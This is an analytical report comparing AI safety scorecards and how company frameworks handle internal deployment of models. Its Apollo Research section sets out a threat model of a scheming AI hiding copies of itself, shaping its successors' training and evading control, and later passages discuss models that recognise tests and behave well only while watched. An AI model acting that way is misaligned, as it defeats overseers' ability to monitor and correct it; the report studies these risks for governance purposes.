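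A direct criterion could draw on *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, which recommends that a developer write a risk report whenever it internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, and argue in it why the model is safe to deploy. SaferAI could use its existing scale to score a framework on whether it commits the developer to writing these reports, whether each report must come before use begins, and how the company defines "substantially".

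### Following one mark to the total

A single passage has little effect on a company's total score. Meta, for example, promises to stress-test safeguards on models that it isn't considering for external release. This promise counts towards a criterion on which a company scores highly only if it justifies in advance that its safeguards will be strong enough. SaferAI suggests that a company could use experiments to show that a certain amount of training would make the model resist 99.9% of attempts to get round its restrictions. None of the twelve companies offers anything like this, but SaferAI gives partial credit for a process that would produce such evidence, and Meta's and Anthropic's stress tests each earn 25% on that basis.

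The mark then passes through four rounds of averaging:

1. *Deployment measures.* The precise definition of safeguards counts for 60% and the evidence for them for 40%. Meta has 25% on both, so its result is 25%.
2. *All safeguards.* Containment measures count for 35%, deployment measures for 35% and assurance processes for 30%. Meta has 10%, 25% and 8%, which gives about 15%.
3. *Risk treatment.* Safeguards count for half and monitoring for the other half. Meta has 15% and 24%, which gives about 20%.
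4. *Total.* Each dimension counts for a quarter. Meta has 23%, 27%, 20% and 15%, which gives 21%.

This criterion makes up 1.75% of the total (the product of the weights, 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.25), so Meta's mark of 25% contributes 0.44 of a percentage point. Meta's total would still round to 21% if it deleted the passage and the mark fell to zero, and would rise to about 22%, still behind G42, if it wrote a perfect justification.

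SaferAI sees a shortcoming in Meta's committing to this stress test of safeguards *only* for models it isn't considering for release, because released models reach many more potential attackers. Someone studying internal deployment would see one of the few commitments that apply specifically to models kept inside the company. Both readings are fair, but the commitment is still limited, because a stress test of safeguards doesn't restrict what staff may do, and SaferAI's account doesn't say that Meta must finish the test before staff begin using the model.

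Adding a criterion on internal use would let readers see how each company scored on it, but it wouldn't change the totals much. The average weight of the 65 criteria is about 1.5%, so a company with a perfect rule on internal use would gain about 1.5 percentage points over a company with none, which is less than the gap between Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's scores.

### How far to trust the marks

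SaferAI says its criteria measure whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could define its capability thresholds precisely but set them too high to catch a dangerous model, or commit to outside audits but choose an auditor without the expertise. The method can't detect these problems without internal documents and data on how safeguards perform, according to SaferAI. A criterion on internal use would have the same limitation. For example, Google DeepMind would earn credit for its rule on large internal deployments even though it doesn't define how large a deployment must be.

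SaferAI looks only at documents, so it can't see whether a company has implemented its measures. The wording of its scale makes this easy to forget. SaferAI describes a mark of 90% as one where "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature", which sounds like a judgement on what a company does. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) said that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way, which is close to SaferAI's own description.

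Graders also have to use judgement, especially between neighbouring marks such as 25% and 50%. SaferAI seems to have changed two of its marks for the same OpenAI text. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reproduces SaferAI's governance marks from mid-2025, which the institute used in its own index. OpenAI then had 50% for its protocols on whether to go ahead with a model and 50% for its incident procedures. In the latest version of SaferAI's paper, it has 75% and 25%. SaferAI names only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during its analysis, which suggests that OpenAI's text had not changed. The two changes cancel out, so OpenAI's mark for decision-making is 28% both times.

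Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could mark the same passage differently. They therefore had two more researchers review every mark for consistency, and published the quotations and reasoning behind each one so that readers who disagree can see exactly where. This works well for readers prepared to read parts of a commentary of more than 100,000 words, but it doesn't help those who see only that Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. Changing a few marks could move a score by more than that one-point difference.

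A company's practice may also be better or worse than its text. As an example of worse practice, SaferAI cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document much like a system card) although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Other companies may do more than they write. SaferAI responds that it chose criteria for things companies should make public, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. It concedes that precise promises can expose a company to legal liability, but sees that exposure as the accountability frameworks should provide. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The risk of liability also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to write "may" about something the company always does, and SaferAI's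 scores would then understate the company's practice.

SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest. It helped write G42's framework, which it ranks third, ahead of those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The ranking needn't be due to favouritism, since people who know the criteria will tend to write a document that meets them. G42 also makes some firm commitments, including annual external audits of its compliance. Only G42 has a formal management committee for AI risk, for which SaferAI gives it 90%. Meta gets 25% on that criterion, and the difference accounts for about one of the three points between the two companies' totals.

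If SaferAI left out G42, the peer ceiling would fall only slightly, from 54% to about 52%. G42 alone holds the highest mark on only three criteria: the management committee, external audits and the security required at each capability threshold. On those, the next-best company's mark would replace G42's.

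## Apollo Research's 2025 report on internal deployment

GovAI's and SaferAI's grading schemes have no item on internal deployment, but Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, devoted a report to it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published on 17 April 2025, Stix and colleagues ask what could go wrong when a company uses its most advanced systems in-house, and which rules would reduce the danger. They reviewed the companies' frameworks without grading them, read more than twenty passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and looked at how other dangerous industries control products that haven't reached the market.

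According to Stix and colleagues, internally used systems differ from public ones in three ways. The safeguards may be weaker, some employees have access that no customer has, and the company uses the systems for work that shapes its future models. A company may also discover what a system can do by "dogfooding" (using its own product day to day) before it has assessed the system properly. Stix and colleagues are most worried about AI systems that use other AI systems, since one could pass work to another without any employee seeing the request, and a rule about what employees may do wouldn't cover this.

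The report concentrates on two threats, loss of control and a hidden build-up of power inside a company.

### How automated research could weaken human control

The argument about loss of control has six steps:

1. A company puts its best AI system to work on AI research, because skilled researchers are scarce and valuable.
2. The system helps build a more capable successor, which takes over the research, and the cycle repeats.
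3. Progress speeds up, and people find it harder to follow what the systems are doing.
4. One of the systems is a "schemer", which means that it covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to work normally.
5. It uses its access to hide copies of itself, alter how the company trains later models and gain a lasting foothold in the company's computers. Its successors may inherit its goals.
6. By the time anyone notices, people can hardly intervene at all.

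In April 2025, Apollo's premise that companies would hand much of their research to AI was largely a forecast. When Apollo returned to the argument in *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026), it cited public statements by Anthropic and OpenAI that they used AI extensively for tasks researchers and engineers used to do. These are the companies' own accounts, but they make the first step of Apollo's argument much less speculative.

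The next two steps are still forecasts. AI that writes good research code doesn't necessarily produce an accelerating cycle, because experiments also need computing power and time. Stix and colleagues cite predictions that the most advanced systems will match or surpass human intelligence by 2030. Their argument depends only on systems being good enough to do a large share of the research, with people checking less and less of it, and not on that date.

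Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes models that can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model with this ability could hide a bad goal from its testers, but the ability doesn't show that it has one. Anthropic's investigation of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found unwanted behaviour during internal use but no hidden aim. In 2026, Apollo claimed only that a developer could plausibly deploy a scheming system without knowing it, because such a system would by definition try to conceal its intentions.

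Apollo also seems to have become more cautious in its claims about what a scheming AI system could achieve. In its 2026 map, Apollo doesn't assume that the system can carry out every action perfectly or undetected, which leaves the company some chance of stopping it. METR reached a similar view in its access exercise that year. It thought a small rogue deployment was plausible but a highly robust one was not.

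The outcome requires every step to happen, so it is less likely than any single step. That is a good reason not to treat it as probable, but a weaker reason to forgo precautions, because a company can tell whether it is using AI for research but may be unable to tell whether the AI is scheming. Checks at the start of internal use apply while the company can still tell what is happening.

### How a company could gain power unseen

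The second argument applies even if every AI system does exactly what its owners ask. A company that automates its research could pull ahead of its rivals. It would have good reasons to keep its best systems to itself, since they could speed up its work while competitors and regulators saw only its older products. If progress were fast enough, the company might gain economic and political power before governments had any reason to prepare. Stix and colleagues think the company's analytical and strategic abilities could eventually rival those of a state, without a state's democratic checks. If the company had no internal checks either, a small group or even one person might use the systems to stage a coup against a government.

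The incentives in this argument are easy to believe, because any business wants to make its scarcest staff more productive. The coup is far more speculative. Stix and colleagues say the build-up could be "entirely undetected" by outsiders, but the company would probably need large data centres, a lot of electricity and many employees, all of which are hard to hide. Outsiders might still misjudge the importance of this growth if they didn't know how capable the newest model was. A ruler also needs people's obedience, and it isn't clear how far superior analysis could replace it.

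Safety frameworks are poorly suited to this second threat. The people who approve a company's framework may be the people whose power needs limiting, and they can usually rewrite it. A perfectly aligned model wouldn't help, because it would carry out their instructions more reliably.

### What the frameworks of the time contained

The frameworks take up a small part of the report. Stix and colleagues quote passages on internal use from OpenAI and Anthropic in a footnote and don't attempt a systematic comparison like METR's.

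Anthropic's text was the broader of the two. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, summarises the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Some of those measures are grouped under "Deployment Standards", which Anthropic says protect use by customers "as well as internal users (i.e., our employees)". "Deployment" in the policy can therefore include use by staff, a point many companies do not specify.

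But the definition only covers who can fall under the standards. It doesn't require staff to wait for a test, and a specific rule can still exclude them. In version 2.2, which took effect six weeks later, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard for misuse concerned "generally accessible systems", as SaferAI's marking shows. Anthropic has since revised the policy repeatedly, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026, so the report's findings on Anthropic apply to a version that is long out of date.

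OpenAI released version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) two days before Apollo's report came out. In this version, OpenAI promises to evaluate significant agents that it deploys only internally. A forum post from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says the new prominence of misalignment during internal deployment is much better than the old framework's single sentence on alignment. However, the post calls the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate and objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that safeguards work.

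OpenAI's promise of safeguards during development for "Critical" models is also limited because the company expects to revise its framework before the promise would first apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), an evidence sheet for the institute's company index, includes OpenAI's statement that it has no such models and expects to update the framework before it does.

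Neither company's framework addressed the second threat. OpenAI tracked three areas of dangerous capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), none of which includes a company's own accumulation of power. The self-improvement category covers part of how a company could gain that power, but not who controls the result.

### The comparison with other industries

Stix and colleagues compare AI with biology and chemistry, and cover nuclear power and aviation in an appendix. In all four fields, rules restrict how people handle and use dangerous products before they go on sale, even if they are never sold. For example, American law requires a laboratory to register with the federal government before it can hold dangerous pathogens, and each person must pass a security risk assessment before getting access to them.

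Apollo Research identifies three recurring kinds of rule. These require organisations to evaluate risks and put restrictions and oversight in place, to give certain outsiders safety-critical information, and to limit which staff can access or use the product. By 2025, most AI developers' safety frameworks included some rules of the first kind, but usually tied them to a model's release. Limits on staff access existed mainly for model weights.

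The comparison is a good answer to the claim that rules before release are unheard of or unworkable, but it is less useful for deciding what the rules should be. A regulator can list a pathogen by name and knows roughly what it does, whereas a developer may not know what a new model can do until people have tried it. The established industries also have inspectors and decades of accidents to learn from. Precise thresholds are hard to write without an agreed way to measure the danger. Apollo later acknowledged part of this difficulty when it introduced *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), saying that policymakers still had no common understanding of loss of control and no comparable ways of measuring it.

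### The EU memorandum

Apollo's legal review found that some laws might already apply to internal deployment, depending on how regulators interpret words such as "deploy". A follow-up memorandum, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), covers the EU's main AI law, which doesn't refer to internal deployment as explicitly as SB 53 does.

Pistillo finds four ways the EU AI Act might apply to a Californian developer that has an office in Paris, even if it never releases its newest model. The developer may have put the system "into service" for its own use in the EU. It may have placed the system on the EU market by making it available for business use, including its own business. The staff in Paris may count as "deployers" if they use the system. The Act may also apply if the system runs in California and the Paris office uses its output.

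The main exception is for AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, drawing on EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled work at laboratory scale and excludes product development. On this reading, a model built purely to study how models work internally might be exempt, but one that helps develop the company's next commercial model would not be, because that research is aimed at a product. The European Commission could choose a broader reading, perhaps one that covers research on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider.

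The argument is weakest for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act applies to AI *systems* that a company puts into service, but for general-purpose *models* it refers only to placing them on the market. A developer could argue that a model it never sells isn't on the market. Pistillo answers that companies nearly always build an internal model into a larger system with tools and permissions, and that the model then counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act. But the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A dispute might therefore depend on whether an AI researcher is "essential" to the products it helps create. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), Apollo's summary of the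 memorandum, calls the Act's application an open question.

### Five recommendations, and what a framework would need to contain

Stix and colleagues recommend five layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. The table pairs each layer with a commitment that would put it into practice. The commitments' wording and deadlines are illustrative, not Apollo's.

| Recommendation | A commitment that would carry it out |
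| --- | --- |
| Check for scheming, and test controls, before internal use | "Before staff use a new model for anything except testing, we will check it for covert pursuit of unintended goals and test whether our controls would contain it. If it falls short of our published standard on either, staff will not use it." |
| Adopt an internal usage policy | "Only staff whose work requires it may use an unreleased model. The same limits apply to any AI system that uses the model." |
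| Set up oversight bodies | "No internal deployment will begin until the oversight board approves it. If management overrules the board, we will inform the responsible government agency within two days." |
| Share information with selected people | "At least 14 days before internal deployment, we will send the agency a system card, our evaluation results and our safety case." |
| Plan for disasters with governments | "If we find a model evading our controls, we will notify the agency within 24 hours and begin our joint emergency plan." |

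Part of the first recommendation is to extend frameworks explicitly to internal deployment. The shortest way to do this would be to add that "deployment" includes making a model available to staff. OpenAI would then need to have the safeguards it promises for deploying a "High" model ready before its engineers started using the model. But a blanket definition would hinder safety researchers, who need to study versions without the usual refusals. A workable definition would need exceptions for such research, with limits on how many people have access and for how long.

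OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* is much narrower. Its processes cover models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", but the internal coverage is only for risks from models getting round oversight. An employee's misuse of a model with few restrictions would not be covered unless the model also escaped oversight.

A model that recognises a test for scheming may behave well only while the test lasts. Apollo Research accepts this, and says in a memorandum on testing AI for American defence and intelligence agencies that a lack of evidence of scheming doesn't prove its absence. It therefore recommends that testers also find out whether the controls would contain a misaligned model. A framework that required only a clean test result would leave out this second check. Apollo carries out this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in recommending that companies do more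 of it, but the case for testing controls as well as models is still sound.

A usage policy is probably the easiest of the five to write. Stix and colleagues suggest tiers of access according to need, possibly with security clearances for the highest. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for companies shows how specific such a policy could be. The institute asks whether staff must apply for time-limited access to helpful-only models and show a legitimate research need. Another option it lists is logging all inputs and outputs of internal models and keeping the records for at least 30 days. An outside auditor could check either measure.

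Stix and colleagues propose an Internal Deployment Team to handle the technical side and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to make decisions independently. The two bodies would enforce the framework and the usage policy through monitoring and human review. This is the recommendation most relevant to preventing a small group from seizing control, but only if the board can refuse the people who run the company. If the chief executive appoints the members and can dismiss them, the board's approval wouldn't protect anyone against the chief executive. A framework would have to specify who appoints the board and what happens if management ignores it.

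In the report, serious incident reports or whistleblowing would activate the disaster plans. A company's framework can't promise everything in these plans, because a company can't commit a government to respond. It can only commit to report and to keep its own part of the plan ready. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* lists a separate proposal for a national system to track AI incidents, modelled on practice in nuclear power, aviation and biosafety, which would provide the government's part.

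### What outsiders could see, and the cost of telling them

Stix and colleagues had little direct evidence of company practice, and seven months later the Future of Life Institute was still using a questionnaire to ask companies about basic internal safeguards. This lack of information is a much better argument for the requested disclosure than for any claim that companies were careless, because a company with strict internal controls could look much the same from outside as one with none.

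However, publishing a system card for a secret model would alert thieves and show rivals which abilities are within reach. Apollo therefore recommends "targeted" transparency, in which the detailed documents go to cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. In related work, Apollo proposed that companies report on "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that come before a dangerous one. The British and American government institutes that test AI would then know roughly how close a company was to a dangerous capability, while the company kept sensitive details secure.

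That answers much of the security objection, although an agency can also leak. The competitive objection is harder to meet, because delay puts a company at a disadvantage even if nobody learns its secrets. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" race, and if they are right about the strength of its incentives, a company acting alone has little reason to wait for a board's approval. Their account is therefore a reason to prefer legal requirements to voluntary promises.

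Targeted disclosure also gives the public less information than METR wanted. METR's January 2025 argument was partly about the public's consent, which a company doesn't obtain by telling an agency in confidence. Confidential disclosure also wouldn't help much against a concentration of power if officials were part of the group gaining it. Apollo did argue for transparency to a wider audience, in a TIME article written with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No frontier developer seems to have published a direct reply to the report, so it isn't clear which of the five recommendations companies consider too costly or too risky to adopt.

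## AI Lab Watch's scorecard

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI strategy and governance, graded companies on whether they followed rules for internal deployment, as part of a broader scorecard on his website AI Lab Watch. Stix and colleagues recommended such rules but didn't grade companies on them. Stein-Perlman launched the site on 30 April 2024 and described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) as unincorporated, unfunded, unaffiliated with any organisation and "just me".

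In May 2025 he replaced the original scorecard with a new one. He redid the content from scratch, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated the site in September 2025, so the scores don't reflect anything companies have done since.

Stein-Perlman listed actions that would make AI development safer, then collected public information on whether each company was taking them. Safety frameworks were only one source of that information. In early 2025, he called all the existing frameworks "super weak" and told readers not to expect them to matter. He also advised people to assume that every company would do whatever its leadership wanted. Someone who assumes this has good reason to grade companies on their actions and give them little credit for promises.

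### Categories, weights and scores

The scorecard covered seven companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. Stein-Perlman grouped his criteria into seven categories and weighted them by how important they currently were for safety and how much the available evidence revealed about a company. These were the scores on AI Lab Watch on 13 July 2025:

| Category (weight) | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
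| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment (27%) | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention (21%) | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research (14%) | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention (12%) | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security (12%) | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
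| Sharing information on risks (8%) | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning (6%) | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Overall** | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

Only the scheming category singles out internal deployment. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to prepare for models that scheme against them, "especially during internal deployment". If a company couldn't reliably prevent scheming, he wanted it to be ready to catch some scheming models and to use models safely even though they might be scheming.

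Google DeepMind scored highest in this category, with 8%. Anthropic scored 3%, and the other five companies each scored 2%. OpenAI's framework already addressed misaligned models in internal use, but OpenAI scored the same as DeepSeek, which wasn't among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared. Any credit Stein-Perlman gave for OpenAI's wording was too small to show in the score.

The scheming category has a large effect on the totals. Full marks in it, with no other changes, would have raised Anthropic's overall score from 27% to about 48%. By comparison, the average criterion in SaferAI's ratings is worth about 1.5 points.

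The scorecard placed other risks from internal use in different categories or in none. The security category covered theft, and there Stein-Perlman asked companies to protect weights and code against the most capable state attackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. His misuse category concerned customers who reach a model through an API (the interface through which outside software sends it requests). None of the category descriptions mentioned an employee misusing an unreleased model or a company using one to gain power.

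### What counted as evidence

Scores depended on what a company had disclosed about its tests, research, security and plans. For risk assessment, Stein-Perlman looked for tests of dangerous capabilities and experiments on how much a model helps people do harm. Several companies had published such tests, which helps explain why the top scores were much higher for risk assessment than for scheming.

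For scheming, he was most interested in "control", meaning measures meant to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it tries to get round them. One example is monitoring what the model does when staff use it. In his early-2025 comments, he wrote that the companies were doing nothing on control except a little research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those were also the only two companies to score above 2% that July.

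### His reading of the frameworks

Stein-Perlman also reviewed individual frameworks, and these reviews are more informative about internal use than the percentages. In *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, from May 2024, he complained that Google DeepMind's first framework didn't specify whether "deployment" included internal deployment. The word's normal usage and the framework's focus on misuse suggested that it didn't, but the framework also listed machine-learning research as a dangerous capability, which made little sense unless internal use counted. Two weeks earlier, he had sent a senior member of staff advice on avoiding ambiguity in these documents, and this point was first on the list.

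Rohin Shah, a senior researcher at the company, replied that "deployment" meant external deployment unless otherwise stated. He said that one of the framework's higher safeguard levels did discuss internal use, and that the machine-learning threshold would require the company to think about it. Stein-Perlman answered that the passage mentioned only "internal access of the critical capability", which sounded like a rule against misuse by staff. He was more worried about a model that schemed and escaped while the company was using it for research. Shah agreed that the safeguards addressed only misuse, and said the company had started with misuse because it seemed likely to appear first.

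Readers rarely get such a direct answer about what a framework means. This one settled the question of scope and showed that the gap was deliberate, at least for the time being. But it appeared in a forum comment, so anyone who read only the framework would still have had to guess its scope.

Two weeks later, in *Companies' safety plans neglect risks from scheming AI*, Stein-Perlman compared that text with the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks and the Seoul commitments. He found much the same reasoning in all four: the company checks for dangerous capabilities before external deployment, and adds safeguards if it finds them. The differences on internal use were these:

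- *Anthropic* applied its plan to internal as well as external deployment. For models at its third safety level, it promised to monitor internal use for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". Stein-Perlman thought this neither aimed at preventing a model's escape nor sufficient to do so, but Anthropic had committed to expand the plan before it developed models that posed that risk.
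- *OpenAI* defined deployment as ways of releasing a technology "for external impact". It did restrict the development of models at its "Critical" level, which would restrict their internal use too. Stein-Perlman considered that level extremely high, and found it unclear what would count as the "dependable evidence" of alignment that OpenAI required.
- *Google DeepMind* mentioned inappropriate access by insiders at two levels of safeguards, but had no plan yet for putting those levels into effect.

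The next version of Google DeepMind's framework, in early 2025, dealt with some of this. Stein-Perlman welcomed its references to deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developer's aims), monitoring, and tests of whether controls would hold, but he found it "not very commitment-y". For instance, the company wrote that it "intended" to evaluate its most powerful models regularly and that its recommended security levels might change, which left it free not to act.

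Stein-Perlman's review of OpenAI's second framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is the most detailed on internal use. He welcomed the new attention to internal deployment, but one of his main objections concerned what triggers the safeguards. As he read the text, a "High" rating in cybersecurity would probably require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, while a "High" rating in AI self-improvement would require only security controls. The self-improvement rating is for a model that would help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a highly capable engineer as an assistant. Because a company would be especially keen to use such a model in-house, Stein-Perlman wanted this rating to trigger the misalignment safeguards as well.

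This gap may matter less in practice, because a model that can do an engineer's work may also be good enough at hacking to reach the cybersecurity threshold. But OpenAI's text doesn't guarantee this, and Stein-Perlman thought the cybersecurity threshold was vague and possibly too high. He was also unsure of his reading. The safeguards might also depend on whether a model could work by itself for long periods, which OpenAI listed separately as a research category.

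Another of his main objections was to the standard for the safeguards, which had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a misaligned model escaping human control and causing severe harm. He thought this standard was almost uninformative because it would be right for a model at any level of danger. The framework's wording supports him, because OpenAI uses the same phrase for "High" models before deployment and "Critical" models during development.

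OpenAI listed several ways to show that the standard had been met but didn't specify which of them would be enough. One was to test how the model behaves. Stein-Perlman argued that a model could pass by taking catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during the test. Apollo gave a similar reason for testing controls as well as models.

### Why marks for practice and marks for text differ

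Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5% on AI Lab Watch, while SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%. Percentages on the two scorecards aren't directly comparable, so the gap between the companies on each is more informative than the scores.

Meta's framework contains thresholds, limits on access and a promise to stress-test some safeguards, all of which a reviewer grading the text could credit. Stein-Perlman wanted evidence of action, and gave Meta 1% for risk assessment and zero in four other categories. After weighting, safety research contributed about 3.9 points to Meta's overall score of 5% and everything else about 0.7, so the score reflects very little about how Meta treated its internal models.

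Google DeepMind's scores from AI Lab Watch and SaferAI are nearly equal, but for different reasons. About three-quarters of its AI Lab Watch total came from risk assessment and safety research. SaferAI grades only frameworks, so that work couldn't raise its score there. SaferAI also graded the September 2025 version of the framework, which came out after AI Lab Watch's July scores.

A company can therefore improve one score without affecting the other. Writing a strict rule on internal use could immediately raise the score for its written policy, but someone grading practice would want to see the rule applied. Anthropic's 24-hour check on Claude Mythos Preview is the sort of action Stein-Perlman was collecting, although his last update came months before Anthropic disclosed it. The check by itself earns no credit from SaferAI.

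### One assessor's judgement

Stein-Perlman acknowledges on the site that the scores and weights are "largely judgment calls" and that he endorses the words more than the numbers. When he announced the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers. He replied that they were much better than nothing and that he knew of no better design. Another reader called it silly to give percentages based on guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. SaferAI, by contrast, defines each step on its scale.

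Weighting all seven categories equally would barely change the ranking. Anthropic would score about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, and the only change in the order would be that xAI drew level with Meta. Google DeepMind could overtake Anthropic only if a reader cared mainly about scheming, extreme security and planning, the three categories in which it scored higher. But one person decided both the marks and which actions to include, and reweighting doesn't test either of those decisions.

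A discussion under his May 2024 review shows how much that judgement can matter. A commenter thought Stein-Perlman was too generous to Anthropic in calling its framework promising and OpenAI's unpromising. The commenter argued that OpenAI had at least proposed rules for very dangerous models, while Anthropic had put off writing any. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic covered internal deployment and OpenAI hardly did, and that Anthropic acknowledged the gap in its plan. The commenter then agreed with nearly all his individual points but still disagreed with the overall verdict. A scorecard with more than one grader could show such disagreement, as GovAI's proposed surveys would.

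Relying on public information is a more serious problem for internal deployment than for most topics, because little of what happens inside a company becomes public. A score of 2% for scheming means Stein-Perlman found almost no public evidence of preparation. The company may have done nothing to prepare, or it may have had a monitoring system it never mentioned.

Google DeepMind's first framework made the company's security look worse than it was. It put existing security at level 0 of 4, which surprised Stein-Perlman, who had assumed Google was already at level 2 or 3. Shah explained that the framework left out many measures because Google already took them. These included a programme against insider threats and advanced "red-teaming", in which testers attack a company's own systems.

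Stein-Perlman had little choice but to mark undisclosed work as absent, though. If he had given credit for work nobody could see, every company could have claimed it, and the scores would have rewarded secrecy. His approach also gives companies a reason to publish, which they can do without revealing details useful to an attacker. He suggested statements as simple as "we got competent red-teamers to try attack X and they failed". His scheming scores are best read as a measure of what companies had shown the public by mid-2025, and on that measure the differences between 2%, 3% and 8% are too small to support much of a ranking.

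In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their published safeguards for internal systems, and its grades ranged from C+ to F.

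## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

A panel of seven experts grades companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute also sends each company a survey, whereas Stein-Perlman worked alone and used only public information. Three of the survey questions are about internal deployment, and the institute also gathers evidence on how companies monitor the models their own staff use. The Index therefore covers internal use more directly than SaferAI's ratings do, but the panel doesn't grade internal use separately, and seven of the nine companies answered at most one of the three questions.

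### How the panel arrives at a grade

The institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its panel includes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Robert Trager, who studies international governance at Oxford; and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

The panel grades each company in six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. The institute divides these domains into 37 indicators. An indicator is usually a heading under which the institute collects facts. Reviewers read the facts and grade the domain as a whole, whereas SaferAI gives a mark for each of its criteria.

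For the Summer 2026 edition, the process went as follows:

1. The institute's staff searched company policies, system cards, research papers and news reports for evidence on each indicator, up to 3 June 2026.
2. On 20 April they emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions about matters that companies seldom publish.
3. They arranged the evidence in grading sheets, which set the companies side by side under each indicator and identify the survey answers.
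4. Reviewers gave each company a grade from A+ to F in the domains that matched their expertise. They could add reasons and recommendations.
5. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall grade.

Reviewers grade each company against a short description of each letter grade, not against the other companies, so they could fail every company. An A for Risk Assessment, for example, requires comprehensive evaluations with independent review. But the institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer might treat the monitoring of internal models as the most important factor in a company's existential safety grade while another might disregard it.

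This freedom is useful in a young field because an expert can respond to a serious problem that no scoring scheme anticipated. GovAI also recommended surveying experts, but it wanted more than twenty experts. The Index has seven, and not all of them grade every domain.

The Index also assesses both written policy and practice. In the Safety Frameworks domain, the panel does its own scoring of companies' published policies under SaferAI's four headings. In Risk Assessment, reviewers consider tests that companies have carried out. A company with a good policy and poor testing should therefore do well in the first domain and badly in the second.

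### The four editions

For the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven experts assessed six companies in six domains. The institute's web page for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) dates that edition to November 2024, but the institute's July 2025 report dates it to December. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered seven companies with 33 indicators, and the winter edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered eight with 35. The summer edition of July 2026, the latest on the institute's page, added the French company Mistral and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The institute calls the Index biannual, so the next edition should appear around the end of 2026.

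The table gives the overall grades in the last three editions, with the scores behind them.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
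| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The scores follow the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and a C 2.0. The institute seems to round down to the nearest grade, since it gives Anthropic a C+ for a score of 2.66, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. In the Summer 2026 report, the results table gives OpenAI a C, but the paragraph introducing the table gives it a C+. By that rule the table is right, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3.

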